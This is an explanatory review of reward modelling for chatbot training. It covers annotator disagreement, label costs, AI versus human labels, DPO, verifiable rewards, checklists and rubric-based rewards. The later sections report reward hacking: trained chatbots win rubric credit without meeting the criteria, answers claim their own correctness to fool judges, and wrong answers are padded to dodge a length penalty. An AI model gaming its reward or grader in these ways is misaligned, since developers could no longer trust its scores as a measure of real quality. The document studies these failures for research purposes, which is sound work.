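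The trade-off describes where the loss comes from, but it doesn't show that detail does harm. In the example, the best possible total is about 0.057 per comparison between different answers, with or without the extra detail. More generally, a reward model with a more detailed representation can give the same scores as before without using the extra detail, so its best possible loss can't be higher. If the measured total rises, the scores probably weren't the best possible ones for that representation. Dong and colleagues do support the narrower conclusion that a bigger or better network won't remove the part of the loss that comes from people wanting different things.

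### Several reward models instead of one

To address disagreement, Halpern and colleagues propose pairwise calibration, in which the weighted votes of several reward models match the split among annotators. Each reward model represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train a separate chatbot.

The set doesn't have to be large. If a developer could copy the preferences of k annotators picked at random, the average squared difference between their vote split and the population's would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five copies would therefore keep the typical error within ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size. The researchers also prove that the developer can drop the most extreme reward models with limited loss of accuracy. However, finding a perfectly matching set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they instead train each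 new reward model to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

They tested this with up to eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four were enough to beat the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off after about six. But the single reward in this comparison always assigns 100% probability to the majority's choice. When people split 60–40 on a pair, that gives a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry score that predicts 60% would have no error. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over a chatbot that optimisation has already pushed to the majority's answer, but not over a calibrated score.

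The method costs more at every stage. Several people must judge each pair, and the developer must keep all their votes, whereas many datasets store only the majority's choice. The developer must also train each additional reward model and each chatbot separately. The resulting points of view may not match those of any real group, because infinitely many different populations would produce the same vote splits.

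Another option needs only one reward model and uses the score ranges with which Siththaranjan and colleagues detect hidden context. A developer can score each answer cautiously, by the bottom of its range, so that answers on which judges disagree score low. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled Anthropic data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. This caution suits safety, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse because it penalises advice that is vital to a few people and mildly annoying to the rest.

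### Personal reward models

Another approach is to predict what each user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question came with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that deliberately avoided it.

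Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, averaging at least 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and between 4.3 and 4.7 for the second. On the user's own criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. The paired answers therefore differ mostly in how well they fit the user's taste, but also somewhat in general quality.

| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
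|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, told nothing about the user | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Best fine-tuned reward model, given a user profile | 68.0% | 70.5% | 69.1% |

The top row shows the best results among the general models. Ma and colleagues take these scores as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but a judge that has no information about the user can't be expected to know the user's taste. The models score above 50% because many users share some personal wishes, such as wanting practical advice. The gap of more than 20 points between the first two rows is more informative, because it suggests that the models score low for lack of information about the user. The second row overstates the judge's ability, though, since the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria.

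Getting that information from a user's history was difficult. Adding a user's past posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When the researchers trained another model to turn the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. For fine-tuned models with an 8-billion-parameter base, adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 cases. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the results were mixed, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model got slightly worse.

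The benchmark was a harsh test of personal reward models because it has only one question per user. Several of the methods learn a user's taste from many of that user's choices, so the researchers had to adapt them to work without that record. A service with regular users would have more choices to learn from, but it would have to collect and store them. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers too closely can create echo chambers and reinforce biases.

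### Would any shared assistant have the same problem?

A defender of the single reward can reply that the limitation comes from sharing one assistant. If everyone uses the same chatbot and it has no information about who is asking, then when users disagree, some will get an answer they like less, whatever form the reward takes.

This is a good answer to the MaxMin-RLHF theorem, which compares the shared chatbot with one built for a single group. By that standard, every shared chatbot falls short for someone, including the one the max-min method produces. It's also a good answer to the Condorcet paradox. Whichever of the three answers the assistant gives, two of the three judges would prefer the same alternative, and no training method can change that.

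A fixed choice can satisfy more users than random variety. In the 60–40 example, an assistant that always writes A gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. If it instead writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, without knowing who is asking, only 52% get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Random variety does make the assistant's output as a whole more representative, which may be worth having for stories or brainstorming.

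The reply is weaker against the other results, because some compromises are better than others. The max-min chatbot served the simulated minority much better without visibly serving the majority worse, so the pooled reward did not produce the best compromise available. The Borda results show that the pooled reward's compromise can depend on which other answers are in the dataset, and the Pell Grant example shows that it can fail to reflect how much is at stake for each person. Developers who accept that compromise is necessary still have to choose one, and those who use ordinary training get the pooled reward's compromise by default.

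The reply also overlooks that the assistant can often find out who is asking, either by asking a question or by reading what the user has already written. It can also avoid the choice by giving both answers and saying whom each one suits. The college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant in one line and let students who need it ask for more. None of this requires more than one reward model. If a developer included a description of the user in the prompt and collected labels from people who fit it, a single model could score the same answer high for one user and low for another.

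## What do preference labels and reward models cost?

A developer who trains a chatbot on a learned reward pays for preference labels, for training the reward model and running it while the chatbot trains, and for new labels as the chatbot changes. Labels from people usually cost far more than the computing for the reward model, while labels from a language model can cost about the same as that computing.

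### The price of a label

Lambert puts one human preference at about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10. A preference from a language model costs less than a cent. The price decides what kind of project is possible:

| Price per pair | Cost of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000,000 |
| $1 | $100,000 |
| $0.01 | $1,000 |

Earlier estimates show a smaller gap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) puts a human label at $0.67 and a GPT-4 label at $0.06, using 2023 prices. The human figure uses Google's annotation service rate of about $0.11 per 50 words and assumes that the annotator reads a Reddit post and two short summaries, 304 words in all. At the same rate, comparing two 1,000-word answers would cost $4.40. The AI figure includes a written explanation and a second run with the summaries in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour one position. Neither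 figure includes setting up the work or training annotators.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tencent paid ¥6.3 (roughly $0.90) for three people to judge one pair of answers, while ChatGPT labelled all nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and the paper says human labels for those cost about ¥150, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each would cost ¥227. On either figure, human labelling cost hundreds of times as much as ChatGPT labelling.

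*Skywork-Reward-V2* paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, less than Lambert's range. It had fewer than 20 annotators, and some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. The project produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and a bill between $8,000 and $84,000. For a company, the nine months may well have mattered more than the bill.

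None of these prices is specifically for doctors or lawyers, but the Chinese legal benchmark by Huang and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Law students spent 560 hours checking pairs, and 1,331 pairs survived, which is about 25 minutes per surviving pair. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $21 a pair, or $2.1 million for 100,000 pairs. This estimate is probably too high because training data needs less care than a benchmark, but practising lawyers charge more than $50 an hour. When the Skywork annotators met pairs that only a specialist could judge, the team had them rely on language models with search tools instead of hiring specialists.

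### The computing bill

Computing costs can be estimated from two rules of thumb:

training: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

scoring: operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 290,000 preference pairs takes about 2.8 × 10^19 operations, assuming each prompt and answer together run to 1,000 tokens. A modern data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 19 hours, which costs about $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. By the same calculation, training on 26 million pairs, as the Skywork team eventually did, would cost about $5,200.

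Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs. But even 100 runs on 290,000 pairs would cost about $6,000, while the same number of human labels at $1 each would cost $290,000.

Running the reward model is cheap too. Scoring a million answers of the same length would take about 11 GPU-hours, or $33. An AI judge at a cent per answer would cost $10,000, and people at $1 per answer would cost $1 million. A reward model saves money because the developer pays for the labels once and can then score as many answers as training requires. However, the developer needs enough GPU memory for a second model, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters would need over 40 times as much computation.

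Training the chatbot can cost much more than the preference labels or the reward model. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $340,000 at $3 an hour. That run used verifiable rewards and needed no preference labels or learned reward model, so a developer who drops the reward model still has to pay for reinforcement learning.

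### Labels go stale

Reward models work best on answers like those they were trained on, and a chatbot's answers change during training. Developers therefore prefer on-policy labels, which compare answers from the current chatbot or a closely related one. In 2023, Meta collected more than 1.4 million labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages. At today's $1 to $10 a label, repeating that would cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

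In Lambert's account of these purchases, a small contract is worth about $500,000 and might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks correcting the instructions, and the buyer discards more of the early data than of the later data. Buyers need to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead. If the buyer's training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they can become outdated before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. The price per useful label is therefore higher than the contract price. If a buyer discards 30% of labels bought at $1 each, each remaining label costs $1.43.

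It is less clear how much a project needs to renew its labels. The Skywork team built its dataset from more than 40 public collections, with answers from many different language models, and used the resulting reward models to train two small chatbots. Over four chat benchmarks, the Llama chatbot's average rose from 33.2 to 40.9 and the Qwen chatbot's from 40.0 to 52.3. Training with an older Skywork reward model three times the size raised them to 34.4 and 49.0. So labels on other models' answers can be good enough, at least for one round of training. However, the training prompts came from the same pool as the preference data, which made the chatbots' answers easier for the reward model to score. Malik and colleagues had found that some high-scoring reward models did badly with a chatbot from a different base model.

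### How many labels are enough?

Early projects used many labels. For InstructGPT, judges ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking costs less than judging every pair separately because the judge reads each answer only once, but the pairs share answers, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs.

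*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion, after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million in an early version of the dataset. People had not labelled most of the 290,000 pairs, and the team could only pick good pairs because it had already paid for the human labels that guided the selection, so the figure doesn't show how many labels a good reward model needs.

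More preference data helped very little without selection. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the team's starting set barely improved the reward model. Training on nearly all the popular public preference datasets at once gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

To match the earlier 70-billion-parameter model with $50,000, the team also suggests collecting 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, then 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 and several million automatic checks at $0.01. The labels alone would use up the $50,000, and three million checks would add $30,000. The plan is still far cheaper than paying people to label everything, since 500,000 human labels at $0.50 would cost $250,000.

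### How people and AI shared the labelling

The Skywork pipeline used its expensive labels mainly to steer the cheap ones. It started from 80,000 existing pairs and went through eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Language models describe each pair: the kind of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, and what a good answer should contain.
2. People check a small share of the pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
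3. The team trains a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each test pair, a program fetches similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetches eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and fewer the more confident a correct prediction was (four at 60% confidence, one at 90%).
5. Several language models label the new pairs and combine their votes. Their instructions include similar pairs that people have already labelled.

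After the eight rounds, the team processed tens of millions of remaining pairs automatically. It trained a second reward model only on the human labels, then used it with the main reward model and the AI judges to decide which original labels to trust. The team kept about 26 million of 40 million pairs.

The human labels made a clear difference. When the team repeated the eight rounds without any human guidance, the average score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 with it. The gap widened when the team also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed, to 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it. But a separate test, which varied how the annotators worked, shows that much depends on what the annotators have to work with:

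| How people checked the new pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw the AI-written descriptions | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Labels from people who only read two answers and picked one added 0.4 points. In a similar test, AI labels without human guidance added 0.1. Both gains are small and could be due to chance. The cheapest human labels cost much more than AI labels and were not clearly better, so they may be poor value. The larger gain came from people who had the means to check facts and code.

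### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also save money through active learning, which means labelling only the pairs that will improve the reward model most. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers answer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about the difference between the two answers' scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a label on the uncertain pair gives about five times as much information as a label on the easy one.

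Labels are more useful on pairs unlike anything in the training data than on pairs chosen only because the reward model predicts 50%. A 50% prediction may already be right because the judges really are split, and another label would then change little. Finding the unfamiliar pairs takes a reward model that gives a range for each score. *RewardUQ* lists several projects that use such ranges to choose pairs, but notes that most use one method without comparing it systematically with others.

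The second problem is that labelers get hard pairs wrong more often. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model label pairs of summaries and found it less accurate on pairs where human annotators had been less confident. Suppose an AI judge gives the wrong label 40% of the time on the even split above and 5% of the time on the easy pair. The hard pair's advantage then reverses, and the easy pair carries about twice as much information.

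Lin and colleagues avoid labelling most pairs. They ask a language model for a deliberately good answer and a deliberately bad one, and assume that the first is better. They also pair the good and bad answers with ordinary ones, which gives pairs of medium difficulty. Only pairs of two ordinary answers, the hardest quarter of the data, need labels. The reward model learns from the easy pairs first. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting chatbot to the untrained one. Every row uses Llama 3 8B as the base and the same number of pairs.

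| Training data for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, all labelled by AI | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Good against bad answers only, no labels | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Mixture, from easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Same mixture, stages shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Same mixture, from hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The mixture needed a quarter of the labels and gave better results than labelling everything, but that advantage disappeared when the stages were shuffled. The method also depends on a language model that can reliably write better and worse answers on request. GPT-4o rated the assumed ranking as wrong for 11% to 15% of the medium pairs from a small Gemma model, but for 1% to 3% of those from Qwen2.5-32B. Since AI labels cost less than a cent each, the saving would matter most if people labelled the hard quarter, which Lin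 and colleagues didn't test.

### Are AI labels as good as human ones?

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. They trained one set of reward models on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and then trained a chatbot with each. For summaries, people preferred the chatbot trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two chatbots directly, neither had a clear advantage. On prompts that tested for harmful answers, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the chatbot trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels.

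The reward models trained on AI labels were nevertheless 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human choices, depending on the task. Here too, pairwise accuracy did not predict the result of training.

Li and colleagues had less success with ChatGPT's labels on a broader set of tasks. The labels matched those of human checkers on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 50%. People preferred the resulting chatbot's style, but the share of its answers that they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the correct answers to the maths and multiple-choice questions, its labelling accuracy on both rose to at least 80%, the cost per prompt rose from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, and satisfaction ended 2.08 points above the starting level. With 240 test prompts, the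 changes in satisfaction amount to 11 and five answers, so they are weak evidence about the chatbot, but the change in label accuracy is more convincing. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, but the same weakness could appear wherever the judge can't solve the problem itself.

AI labels may be about as good as quick human judgements but worse than careful ones, which would reconcile the results of Lee and colleagues with the Skywork experiments, where human guidance mattered a lot. Lee and colleagues used existing datasets in which people compared answers, while the Skywork annotators got most of their advantage from looking things up. Summaries of Reddit posts also need less checking than answers to questions about facts or code.

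Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. If an AI judge favours flattery, as some did in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, training on more of its labels will reinforce that preference. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels later. He reports that many companies still see their human data as a major advantage over competitors.

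A developer can also skip the reward model and have a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Lee and colleagues tried this with a small PaLM 2 model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a chatbot whose reward model had learned from the same small model's labels. Direct scoring removes the labelling stage, and the judge doesn't need retraining as the chatbot changes. But the developer pays for a judgement on every answer, which at a cent each would be $10,000 per million answers. A small judge on the developer's own machines would be much cheaper.

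### What direct preference optimisation saves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. It starts from the formula for the best policy in RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + f(x)

As before, π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The term f(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the margin, and the Bradley-Terry loss then depends only on the probabilities that these two models give the answers:

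loss = −log σ( β · log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. This implies a 53% chance that a judge would choose the preferred answer. To reach 80%, the odds between the two would have to shift by a factor of about a million. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

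DPO avoids training and running a separate reward model. It also avoids generating new answers throughout training, which saves even more. For Olmo 3, testing a full range of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. A job that ran the whole time used about 1,152 GPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the long reinforcement learning run.

DPO needs the same preference pairs as a separate reward model, so the labels cost just as much. The pairs also become less useful in the same way when they compare another model's answers. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model and still reduces each answer to one number, though no separate network computes it. Developers can reduce labeling costs by combining DPO with AI feedback. This combination became popular after the release of UltraFeedback, an early public dataset of AI preferences, and it made preference training possible for groups that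 couldn't afford human labels.

### Would several scores cost less?

Most of the costs above come from learning a reward from judgements, so they would remain if the reward model had five outputs instead of one. Gulhane and Indurthi present cost as a fault of single-signal rewards, but they avoid part of it by using a small embedding model in place of a trained reward model. This changes how the score is computed more than how many scores there are.

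Scoring attributes separately can make labels more expensive. Suppose a judge needs two minutes to read two answers and 15 seconds to choose between them. One overall choice takes 2.25 minutes. Choosing on five attributes takes 3.25 minutes, which is only 44% more because the judge reads the answers once. If each attribute needs a different expert, all five experts must read the answers, and the labels cost five times as much as one overall choice.

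With AI labels, the extra cost of collecting several ratings per answer hardly matters. ENCORE uses ten safety ratings for each answer in 70,000 pairs, or 1.4 million in total. At a cent each, they would cost $14,000, and less if the language model gave all ten ratings for an answer at once.

Ratings can reduce the number of labels needed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small reward model trained on 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 human-rated answers scored higher on all three test sets than an ordinary one trained on 400,000 pairs. With five ratings per answer, the small model used about 140,000 human judgements, compared with 400,000 for the ordinary one. Its lead was under one point on familiar data and four points on one of the unfamiliar sets. The experiments used general chat data, so they don't show that a law firm could save lawyers' time in the same way.

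## Do added checks and extra scores repair the failures?

Gulhane and Indurthi want to replace the single learned score with a "portfolio" of rewards. When a training question has a checkable answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a rule marks the chatbot's answer right or wrong. When the question is open, a learned reward model scores the answer. Two more terms apply to every question:

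total reward = accuracy reward + length term + format term

The format term rewards the chatbot for putting its reasoning and its final answer in the required places, and penalises it otherwise. The length term counters a side effect of training: answers grew shorter and often became wrong or incomplete. The chatbot writes eight answers to each question, and the term penalises any wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest right one. If the shortest right answer has 200 tokens, a wrong one with 150 gets a penalty that depends on the 50-token gap, up to a cap. A wrong answer with 210 tokens gets no penalty, so the chatbot can also avoid the penalty by padding its wrong answers.

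An answer counts as right here if its accuracy reward exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold makes sense for rule-based rewards but not for a reward model, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt.

About 16,200 of the 21,192 training questions had checkable answers. Gulhane and Indurthi tried scoring the rest with Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and with a 22-million-parameter embedding model. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward from this model is the similarity between the chatbot's answer and a reference answer. This method needs no preference labels, but somebody has to supply a reference answer for each question without a checkable answer.

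### Results for the hybrid reward

Gulhane and Indurthi trained a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and tested it on three sets of maths problems and two sets of college-level questions (MMMU and MMMU-Pro). The table gives average scores. The percentages are relative to the starting score, so a 14.8% gain is about 5.8 points.

| Reward used in training | Maths average | Relative gain | Average of all five tests |
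|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.3 | – | 39.3 |
| Reward model alone | 42.3 | 7.9% | 41.3 |
| Rules and embedding model | 43.8 | 11.7% | 41.9 |
| Rules and reward model | 44.4 | 13.0% | 42.5 |
| Rules, reward model and format term | 45.1 | 14.8% | 43.1 |
| All of these and the length term | 45.5 | 16.0% | 43.1 |

The paper attributes the 14.8% gain to rules plus the reward model. But the scores behind it are identical to those in a later table for the version with the format term. Without that term, the gain is 13.0%. If the run with the reward model alone also had no format term, the rules added 2.0 points in maths instead of 2.7.

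The length term left the average score across all five tests almost unchanged, at about 43.05, although it raised the score on one maths test by 2.6 points and lowered another by 1.8. Outside maths, the complete method lowered the MMMU score by 0.7 points and raised the MMMU-Pro score by 0.5. On three tests of reading diagrams, charts and documents, every score changed by less than a point.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters gained less, 6.5% in maths and 3.6% overall. Its MMMU score fell by one point. One table appears to show that score rising by 1.7 points, but the column actually lists the model's averages over all five tests. Each result is an average of three training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

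The experiments show that an answer key is a better guide to maths than this reward model, which scored long explanations above correct ones. Gulhane and Indurthi measured neither calibration error nor human preferences, and nearly all the test questions have short, checkable answers, so the results can't show whether the hybrid improved answers to open questions. They also didn't test the rules alone. Replacing the reward model with the tiny embedding model lowered maths scores by between 0.5 and 1.2 points, depending on whether the embedding run included the format term, so the learned score may have contributed little on these tests.

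### The limits of verifiable rewards

A rule that checks answers against a key needs no annotators beyond whoever wrote the key, and fluent wording doesn't affect its score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the main drawbacks of such rules as sparse feedback, less varied answers from the chatbot, and usefulness on only some kinds of task.

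With sparse feedback, the chatbot gets one mark for a whole solution and isn't told which step went wrong. Often the mark carries no information. If a chatbot solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 66% of cases. Every attempt then has the same reward, so the advantages in GRPO are all zero and the chatbot learns nothing from the problem. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 66% of cases, with the same result.

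Right answers can also come from wrong reasoning. In an example that Gulhane and Indurthi present as a success for their method, the question asks for an angle in a figure made of a square and an equilateral triangle. The correct answer is 30°. Their chatbot calculates the angle as 60° − 90° + 90°, which is 60°, but writes 30°. A rule that checks only the final answer gives this response full marks.

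A weak rule can pass a plainly bad answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked for a Spanish translation of a short greeting, and the checking program gave 100 out of 100 to a response that was an incoherent mixture of several languages. They also point out that training only on verifiable instructions teaches correctness and format but neglects style and relevance.

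Even a real gain on a test doesn't prove that the model learned the intended behavior from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on spurious rewards raised scores substantially. A run with random or irrelevant rewards would have been a useful control for the hybrid experiments.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

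Most questions have no answer key, but someone can often list what a good answer should contain. A rubric does this for one prompt at a time. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, and a language model decides which criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

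The formula ignores the minus signs on the weights. Suppose a rubric for treating a minor burn gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending ice. An answer that advises running water but doesn't explain when to see a doctor or recommend ice gets (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. An empty answer gets 0.2 for not recommending ice.

The chatbot still trains on a single number, the sum of the rubric's marks. But the rubric states its standard in words that a developer can read and correct, whereas a reward model infers its standard from thousands of preferences.

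*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, makes much stronger claims. It calls single scores "structurally inadequate" and argues that splitting quality into criteria discourages reward hacking without any further training objective. Experiments can test the second claim, but the first is too strong because a single score can represent very complicated rankings of answers.

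### Checklists against learned scores

In a fairly well-controlled comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues had one chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write two answers to each of a large set of real user requests. Different judges then scored the answers. For each judge, the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in scores and used DPO to train a copy of the chatbot on those preferences.

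For the checklist version, a 72-billion-parameter model was given answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The same model scored each new answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they averaged in the program's result as well.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
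|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure how well a chatbot follows detailed instructions. The last two cover general requests, and their scores here are corrected for style or length.

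The checklist was the only source of preferences that improved all five scores, although it raised IFEval by just 0.4 points under this strict marking. The Skywork reward model did better on both general tests, so the paper's title claims too much. Checklists were better than a learned score at teaching a chatbot to follow instructions that a checklist can spell out, but worse at teaching it whatever else people like in an answer.

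The judge's size could explain part of its advantage over the reward models. But the two 72B judges are the same size, and the one with the checklist did better on every test. The checklist's gain on FollowBench shrank from 3.9 points to 1.4 when the large model wrote it from the request without seeing any answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the judges on the original RewardBench, where the checklist score was less accurate than ArmoRM on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. The gap was widest on safety (71.4% against 90.5%), and they warn that the checklist score is no substitute for safety training. Here too, the more accurate judge didn't produce the better chatbot.

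Adding programs to a judge raised the FollowBench score from 73.8 to 75.3, while programs alone gave 73.6. But when the researchers started from a version of the model without instruction training, adding programs lowered the score from 55.3 to 51.7. Adding a correct check to a good judge can apparently make the result worse, and the paper doesn't explain why.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar, later hybrid. The method uses each prompt to generate a rubric for the open-ended qualities and a program for the hard constraints. It improved a 30-billion-parameter model on every benchmark in the paper and doesn't need a large bank of ready-made rubrics. The comparison with Rubicon-Preview, a rubric-trained version of the same model, can't show which reward is better because the two also differ in training data and settings.

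### How chatbots exploit rubrics

A chatbot can exploit a rubric either by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met or by meeting the criteria with an answer that is bad in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models then marked the answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the criteria on which Qwen had newly gained credit all three panel models rejected.

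| Training judge | Medicine: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical chatbot trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

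In about a third of the judges' mistakes, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. The judges also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for being on the right topic without making the required point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in much the same proportions.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared answers from before and after training. Its members preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained chatbot on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

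The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while less than 9% went to penalties for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained chatbots wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation because they didn't test whether training on rubrics with more penalties would fix the problem.

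The same chatbot improved on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors, but judges without a rubric rated it worse. HealthBench is a set of rubrics, and about three-quarters of its weight also rewards answers for including particular content, so its score may share the bias. The judges without a rubric were language models too, and they may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. Human experts' ratings of overall quality could resolve the conflict, but the study has none.

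Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, tested whether rubrics could be hacked. They had a language model write clinical tasks and rubrics, and then two answers to each task. The model wrote one answer to meet as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and the other as an honest attempt without seeing the rubric. Nearly 99% of the rubrics were hackable.

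That figure depends on a strict definition. A rubric counts as hackable unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, so a rubric that scores them 0.75 and 0.60 fails even though it ranks them correctly. Of the 12,147 exploits, a third contained false statements that no criterion penalised, and another third took advantage of loose wording. For example, an answer can meet a criterion that begins "mentions that" by naming a test without giving its result.

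The judge can also reintroduce a bias towards confident wording. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-certification, in which an answer asserts its own quality, among the biases that enter a rubric reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges can give high scores to answers that simply claim to be correct. It also found that judges often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt, so the rubric score could not be used to distinguish between them.

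### Repairing the rubric

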